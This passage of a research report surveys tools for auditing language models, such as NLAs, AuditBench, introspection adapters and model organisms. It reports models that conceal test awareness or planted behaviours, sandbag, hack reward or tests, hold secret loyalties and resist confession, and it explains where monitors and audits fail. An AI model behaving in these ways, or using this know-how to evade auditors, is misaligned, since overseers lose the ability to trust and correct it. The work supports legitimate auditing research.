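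An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one such conversation, the NLA described the user as a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model began writing in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. To find this with an oracle, they would have had to think of the right question in advance, which would have been hard.

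Researchers can also steer a model by editing these descriptions. In a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the NLA indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end the second line with "rabbit" before it began writing that line. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

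The descriptions contain many invented claims, which researchers call confabulations. One description of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Even so, another model that saw only the descriptions could answer questions about the text's topic, tone or grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy.

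### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic has used NLAs to study models that recognise a test but don't mention it. Developers usually look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but that can be misleading. In a UK AI Security Institute comparison cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

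Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts of Opus 4.6 from 16 evaluations, picked 50 random tokens from each response, and had another model check whether any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to a test. The check flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions used as a baseline, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of the 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for ordinary use on claude.ai. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but declined. Its reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario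 designed to manipulate me."

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness raised or lowered the measure as expected. Rewriting test questions as realistic messages, such as a chemist asking for help with a lab result, lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The researchers do not treat the percentages as exact. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to cover a long response.

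Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, but they doubt that it must be a belief. A state that tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have responded to the same changes in the same way. The distinction matters to anyone relying on the test results, because a model can detect that a question looks like an exam question without this changing its behavior.

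Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know whether a model thought it was being tested. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. When the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared less than 1% of the time. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using tools that were given no information about it. The best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best activation oracle setting scored 0.63. The Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce later, reached 0.72. None of these tools is reliable enough to rule out test awareness in an individual transcript. The experiment did not include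 NLAs, and the model added the sign mainly in response to exam-like formats, so the results are weaker evidence about models that suspect a staged moral dilemma. For now, if the company finds no evidence of test awareness in K3's activations, it can't conclude that K3 mistook the test for real use.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection applies to any NLA description of a model's reasons. Suppose that, according to one description, an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The part about softening bad news could then be missing or false without lowering the score, and the description would identify the activation without explaining what it does.

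In a related result, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a verbalizer's words mean what they appear to mean. If the verbalizer always swapped "loyal" and "disloyal", and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, every reconstruction score would stay the same but a human reader would be misled.

Denamganaï also tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on real conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones that changed only a claim or two. A judge model then ranked the accounts using the NLA's description. The judge closed only 12% of the gap between an uninformed ranking and a perfect one for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. The Qwen descriptions were much better at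 showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. In another test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model to choose a particular answer. A linear probe, a much simpler tool, could detect this from the activation, but the hint never appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

An experiment on fine-tuned models weakens the objection that NLAs merely reproduce the prompt (text inversion). Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of four open-weight models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of the words. The NLA descriptions included a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. An NLA that merely reproduced the prompt would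 have described all the copies identically.

Two groups have tried to make NLAs more truthful. Lek and colleagues found that the loss can fail to reward the verbalizer for useful information. If a description narrows an activation down to two opposite possibilities, their average is zero, so the reconstructor's best single estimate is no better than before. Their version, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, which rewards the verbalizer for ruling out possibilities. In ordinary NLA training on three open models, confabulation got worse as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that confabulation stayed roughly flat. Flow-NLA limited the increase and kept most of the gains in usefulness.

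Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Adding fifty steps with the judge at the end of training worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. However, the judge could only check claims against the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised. The new training therefore did not directly push the NLA to be more accurate about that state, which is what an investigator most wants to understand. Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems got better early in training and then worse, even as reconstruction kept improving.

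### Tools for public models

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and anyone can try them on the website Neuronpedia. Lek and colleagues have trained an NLA for the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus 1.5. Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, and released them with their code. An NLA often works on a fine-tuned copy of its model too, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses NLAs to describe the difference between two versions of a model.

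Kimi K3 is far larger than any of these models, so the company would probably have to train its own tools. A probe would need only labelled examples and enough computing power to run K3 on them. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours to train on one H100 chip, and the one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on the newer H200. NLAs need much more computing power. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or nearly 600 chip-hours. An NLA for K3 would need about 3.7 terabytes of memory to hold K3 itself, a full copy for the verbalizer and two-thirds of another for the reconstructor, and training would need more.

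Using an NLA is also slow. The released NLAs generate about 130 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 2,000-token conversation would take about 260,000 tokens. On three of their four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues found that describing only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat format, was almost as likely to produce a description of the threat as describing them all.

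### Representing a value and having one

If the company found a direction in K3's activations that clearly corresponds to honesty, that would be no reason to think K3 is honest. A model needs to represent honesty to summarise a novel about a con man or recognise a lie in a contract. The same is true of loyalty to a supplier, since K3 could hardly follow an instruction to be impartial without representing partiality.

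Researchers can make an "evil" persona vector from a model that acts evil only when told to. The vector shows that the model can act evil, and steering with it shows how to make the model do so.

Showing that a representation affects a choice is better evidence, but it may still not show that the model holds a value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, so the reward information had evidently influenced its answer. But small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, changed how often the model gave even numbers, and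 the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. These results are not enough to conclude that Opus 4.6 values reward.

An activation also comes from a single situation, so it may contain little information about what the model would do in the many other situations that matter for a value. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

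To make a case that K3 is loyal to a supplier, the company would need to find a direction for that loyalty that is active when K3 compares bids, even when nobody has mentioned loyalty. It would then need to show that subtracting the direction stops K3's recommendations from depending on the supplier's name, and that this holds for new bids, different kinds of documents and cases where favouring the supplier would cost the customer money. Open weights allow all these experiments, but most of the work would be running K3 on many conflicts of interest and recording what it recommends.

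## How much internal access adds when auditors look for hidden behaviour

The company testing Kimi K3 knows what it is worried about, so it can set up conflicts of interest and count the results. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour of any kind first has to guess what that behaviour might be. Reading and altering the model's internals is supposed to make guessing easier. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for giving auditors this access.

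Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the answers, yet outside auditors of the leading closed models were publicly known to have little more access than that at the time. Nobody can try every input, so the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell whether the model or a filter around it produced them. With white-box access, the auditor can study the model's internals, fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities, and search for inputs that make it misbehave by using gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would change the output.

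"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An open-weight release provides only part of this.

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it suits AI systems well, because auditors can query them repeatedly and see how they would really behave. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

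Researchers have since tested this directly. They give a model a known behaviour, hand it to auditors with different tools, and count how often the auditors using each tool identify the behaviour. A model prepared in this way is called a model organism.

### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, some more thoroughly than others.

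The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. Confessions from the models were rare, but the agent did well on behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, because it could detect them without a confession.

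Three other prompting tools gave the agent more control over the text the model continues:

- **Text completion** removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant.
- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling** fixes the first words of the model's answer and lets it carry on from there.

When the agent wrote its own inputs for these tools, it did no better than with chat, succeeding in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs. The researchers then added a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results. The success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling, the three best results in the study.

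None of the five white-box tools did as well. These were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates an activation from the middle of the model directly into likely next words. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered average success by nearly 4 percentage points on the more thoroughly trained models.

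The hardest models to audit had learned their hidden behaviour from conversations and had the more thorough training against confessing it. Average success on them across all tools was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Results for individual models were less one-sided. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked up concepts related to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and prefilling and text completion with the helper led to 15 each. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write the user's messages,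 it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. They use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for what they often found, which was that the output contained the evidence but the agent still failed to identify the behaviour.

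One cause was that the agent used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Another was that some tools gave the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those faults. Its success rate with this steering was 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone.

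Even accurate evidence could be hard to interpret. One model wrote code that passed only the listed tests and presented it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by revealing concepts about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. It could easily have checked a guess against this evidence, but it had to come up with the guess first.

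The comparison therefore reflects both what each tool can reveal and how well one fairly small model used it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The set-up also limited three of the white-box tools, because the agent received readings from 50 fixed prompts and could not choose which conversations to examine. A human specialist, or a stronger agent free to choose the conversations, might have got more from these tools.

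AuditBench supports part of the 2024 argument, since chat alone failed in nearly two-thirds of runs. It gives much less support to the idea that reading activations solves the problem. But it did not test every use of white-box access, because the agent could not fine-tune the models or use gradients to search for inputs.

### Which prompting tools require the weights

Sheshadri and colleagues call the three winning tools black-box because they do not read activations, but some customers of closed services may not be able to use them. The researchers describe only their basic chat set-up as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer.

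Someone who runs K3 from its weights controls the entire text that the model continues. They can leave out the chat template and have the model complete plain text, end the prompt right after the marker that opens the user's turn, or write the first half of the assistant's answer. If a service adds the template on its own servers, customers can't remove it or open a user's turn, and they can write the beginning of an answer only if the provider allows it. In practice, control over the prompt may be more useful to an auditor than access to the activations.

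AuditBench can't show how much internal access adds, because the researchers never had the helper model write ordinary chat prompts. The three tools did well only when the helper sent prompts in bulk, so some of the improvement may have come from trying many more inputs, which a customer of a closed service could also do.

The success of text completion also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Since the four groups are the same size, the overall 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own hidden behaviour is likely to reproduce some of them when it continues raw text. If K3 favours a supplier because of the supplier's advertising, there may be no such documents for it to reproduce.

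### When the auditor could simply ask

A white-box tool can look useful when it only reveals something that the model would have said if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and they give a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *D* is the auditor's record of questions and answers, *V* is any explanation the auditor has obtained from the model, and *W* is the tool's output. *Y* is the model's decision on a new input *X*, and Acc\* is the highest accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting *Y*. *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If *W* adds no information, it can't improve accuracy. If it adds 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025,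 or 5 percentage points. For comparison, a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats.

To measure the effect in practice, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model receives ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The hidden rule uses one to four of these facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false explanation that named entirely different facts.

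An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool, and tried to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's average accuracy.

| Information given to the agent | True explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
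| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient method, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points compared with using only the models' decisions. The other white-box tools added almost nothing.

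The difference probably arises because gradients show how strongly each fact affects the decision, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens mostly showed which facts were in the prompt. Similarly, a probe can find a supplier's country in K3's activations even if K3 ignores it. In the car scenario, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.3% of the variation in scores from methods based on sparse autoencoders or the logit lens.

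The accuracy figures understate how well gradients found the right facts. For example, the agent might learn that horsepower mattered but not the threshold at which the decision changed. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method, but the best of the 78 variants it tried raised accuracy by only another 1 or 2 points.

The rules were artificial and the model was tiny, so the exact gains may not carry over to K3. The agent was also given ten random decisions and could not choose its own questions. A real auditor could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, as the company does when it swaps the suppliers' names. That would probably reduce the advantage of gradients.

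### Audits with and without training data

In Pando the auditor only had to predict what a model would do. Finding out why a model behaves as it does is harder. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a contest in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three of the teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and analysis of the training data.

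Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents to test their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with many odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. The habits all arose because the model had been trained on fictional research about the biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and had learned to do whatever it believed they would score highly. To win, an auditor had to establish that Haiku knew it was exploiting these biases.

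Anthropic reports that, without access to any training data, agents with NLAs won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found an NLA description that linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models. The NLAs had not been trained on the fictional research, although they started as copies of a model that had been.

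This is the clearest case here of internal access revealing something that conversation did not. It is still a weak result for an auditor to rely on, since the agents missed the cause at least 85% of the time. It also helped the agents that the researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but they helped the agents connect those habits to a cause.

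Access to training data changed the results considerably. NLAs still improved the agents' chances when they could search all the data. When they could search only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional research almost immediately, and NLAs then gave no benefit and were close to a distraction. These agents even did better than agents with all the data, because agents with all the data assumed the fault came from post-training and mostly searched the post-training data.

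Someone investigating K3 has the weights but not the data, so the 12% to 15% result is the relevant one. A simple text search was more useful than a sophisticated tool for reading activations, so Casper and colleagues' request for outside-the-box access looks well founded here.

Bazzani and Mossing found another advantage of NLAs, though it may be temporary. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor who wants facts about a text may therefore do better to show the text to a stronger model than to read a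 weaker model's activations.

### Damaged test models

All these experiments assume that a model organism behaves like a model someone might deploy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested this and found that many released organisms are damaged. They examined 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to give explanations. Relative to the original Gemma, these models scored 86% on chat quality and 47% on how natural their written reasoning looked. In one example, a model asked to explain a decision gave no reason because it had learned to answer with a single word. An auditor might mistake this side effect of training for concealment.

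Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same hidden rules with direct preference optimisation, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rules of the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. In a separate collection of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool can therefore look worse than it is when tested on a damaged model. It can also look better than it is, because training on documents sometimes left traces in the activations that gave a quirk away.

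The team then built more realistic model organisms, with biases that a medical model could plausibly pick up from its data. These were biases towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating younger patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. An AI agent audited 163 versions, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias. On the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21.

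Prompting worked better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). This fits Pando's finding that internal tools matter less when a model's output reveals the behaviour. Among models with the racial bias, better medical accuracy went with clearer evidence in the activations, but among those with the gender bias, better chat quality went with weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so they can't say that the loss of quality in some models changed the audit results. Their work is still a good reason not to rank tools using only one set of model organisms.

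### Planted behaviours and diffuse values

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than values a model picks up gradually during training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about their own models. Training a finished model intensively on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of what it represents, and that change can be easy to notice.

If a model has been trained to hint at a secret word, an auditor can look at the activations where the assistant's turn begins, list the concepts they represent, and pick out any that are unrelated to the conversation. If "moon" is active when the user has asked about tax, it is probably the secret word. A tendency that arose naturally may not activate any unrelated concept, because its cause can be an ordinary feature of the prompt.

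In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that work on planted behaviours also explain natural ones. They collected unexpected responses that models gave mainly to real users' prompts, edited the prompts, and measured which edits changed the behaviour. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

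They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had worked overnight to optimise how the tools were used.

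The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. The connection was explicit in NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. If K3 favoured a supplier, its activations might well show the supplier's name and a positive recommendation, but a reader would expect to see both whenever K3 recommended that supplier, whether or not it was biased.

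Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to the discoveries NLAs are best known for. They took four of these cases, including the early Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases. A good hypothesis therefore did not require access to the activations, though NLAs may still have saved the original researchers time.

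These experiments let the tools read activations but excluded steering and other interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. An auditor who can send prompts can run that experiment directly, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. Internal tools are most needed where no clean edit exists, such as when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The tools' failure on easier questions is a bad sign for those cases, but it doesn't prove they will fail there.

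Diffuse values are easier to find in one respect, because they hold across many situations and so should appear in many ordinary answers. Prompting works best for such values, which is why the AuditBench agent could find flattery through conversation alone. But without the original model for comparison, an auditor may see the tendency and mistake it for normal behaviour.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who did not know whom the model favoured never detected a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances when they used a set of standard prompting methods. Cryptographic work that Schneier (2026) highlights in *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* shows that capabilities can be hidden even from someone with full access to the weights. The company choosing between suppliers is in a better position than an auditor with no idea where to look, because it can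 list the suppliers, the developer and the developer's investors, and test K3 for loyalty to each of them by name.

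## Fine-tuning a model and comparing it with its base version

All the tests so far leave Kimi K3's weights as Moonshot AI released them. Someone who has the weights can also train the model a little further and see what behavior this brings out, or compare it with an earlier version to see what training changed. Both approaches are attractive to an auditor who doesn't know where to look, because neither requires a specific suspicion to test.

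### Fine-tuning as a test

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. If a model starts doing something after very little training, it probably already had the ability.

Suppose the company fine-tunes K3 on a few hundred examples in which an assistant answers questions about itself frankly. None of the examples mentions a supplier. When the company then asks the fine-tuned model whether it favours anyone, it names a supplier. The company wants to know whether the original K3 had this bias. It may have had the bias without disclosing it, but the examples may also have taught the new model to answer such questions with a made-up confession.

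To separate these explanations, the company needs a control. It should train a clean model, one like K3 but without the lean, on the same examples with the same settings, and ask it the same questions. If K3 names the supplier in 40 of 100 answers and the clean model does so in 38, the training explains nearly the whole result. If the clean model names the supplier in only 2, the result is good evidence that K3 already had the lean.

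Nobody has a version of K3 without the lean to compare it with. A different developer's model would differ from K3 in many other ways, and K3's base model might have picked up the same lean from the same web pages. The problem is just as serious when someone fine-tunes a model to undo political censorship and then has to decide whether the new answers were already in the model before fine-tuning. Researchers who plant a behaviour themselves have an easier comparison, because they can start from a model without it.

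### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found a way to fine-tune a model into describing its own behaviour without training on that behaviour. They use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone can attach to a model and remove again. Where the model would normally multiply its input *x* by a large matrix *W*, a model with an adapter computes

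*Wx* + *BAx*

Training keeps *W* fixed and adjusts only *A* and *B*, which are long and thin. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, in which *A* reduces the input to 16 numbers and *B* expands them back to 8,192, has only about 262,000.

The researchers began by giving 682 fine-tuned models known behaviours in eight categories. One model mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another adds errors when a user asks it to correct spelling, and another plays down the danger of fire. Each behaviour has its own adapter, Δ*ᵢ*. The researchers then trained one further adapter, *A*, to work with many of these models. At each step they attached a model's behaviour adapter and the shared adapter to the original model *M*, asked a general question such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted only the shared adapter to reduce

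*L*(*A*) = −E[ log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δ*ᵢ* + *A*) ]

where *x* is the question and *y* is a correct description of that model's behaviour. The question is the same for every model but the right answer is not, so the adapter can only succeed if the answer depends on what each model has learned. In a second stage, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

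This design largely addresses the worry that fine-tuning taught the result. The adapter was not trained on the model under investigation, so if that model describes an odd behaviour that was absent from the adapter's training, the description must have come from somewhere else. In a test on Qwen3-14B, adding a single fixed vector at one layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to about 2.4 times the normal rate. One vector can hold little new information about hundreds of models, which suggests that the models already contained the information and the vector only caused them to report it.

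An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs on the 56 AuditBench models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead over prompting may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for text completion with a helper model. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, although all of them had been trained not to confess.

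The researchers ran a harder test on an open copy of the model that puts chocolate into every recipe because it learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. When asked 100 general questions, it admitted to 16 of its 52 planted habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the aim behind these habits.

The adapter gave a weaker but still useful signal on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not underperform. The 33.0% would have been very hard to interpret without that comparison.

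### Where introspection adapters fail

Shenoy and colleagues found that a model with an introspection adapter rarely says it has nothing to report. Even when the model has none of the behaviours used in training, it often claims one of them, especially when they attach the adapter to the original model.

Any loyalty that K3 acquired at Moonshot AI would be present in every copy used to train the adapter, so the adapter could come to treat it as normal. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study K3 itself rather than a modified copy. Shenoy and colleagues tested for this effect with two AuditBench behaviours. When they added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviour was already in the original model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Both models had a rate of 0% without the adapter, so the adapter still helped, but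 an auditor would have to pick out the true reports from many false ones.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) applied an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. Success rates ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, and it was hard to predict which models would do well. One model inserted French phrases when the prompt contained some French, and it described this habit in response to every question. Another switched entirely to French when it saw a particular code, but its answers never mentioned this. For that model and one other, at least 99% of the responses confidently described a behaviour the model did not have.

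When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the settings used to train the French phrases into the model, the adapter went from near-perfect success at reporting them to almost none. An auditor usually doesn't know how somebody else trained a model, so can't tell which result to expect. The adapter's failure to report a loyalty is therefore not evidence that the model has none. When the adapter does report something confidently, the auditor can test it with ordinary prompts.

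Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each model. It compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on neutral text, then keeps the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. The average success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.66, and the share of invented behaviours fell from 0.59 to 0.29. To check whether the reports merely echoed the data, they used the same data to train adapters for five checkpoints of the model that switches to French. The success rate was at most 0.08 at checkpoints where the model had hardly learned the behaviour, and rose above 0.50 once it had. This is a good control, but the method requires the fine-tuning data, which most open-weight developers do not publish.

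Most of this work concerns behaviours that researchers planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. It measures how each model changed on 1,523 safety prompts and trains adapters to describe the changes. The adapters also worked on models and kinds of harm that were not in their training data. This is closer to what a buyer of a fine-tuned model needs, because fine-tuning can cause harmful changes that nobody intended. However, the adapters describe changes from the source model, so they are less suited to finding a bias it already had.

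### Narrow training and broad character

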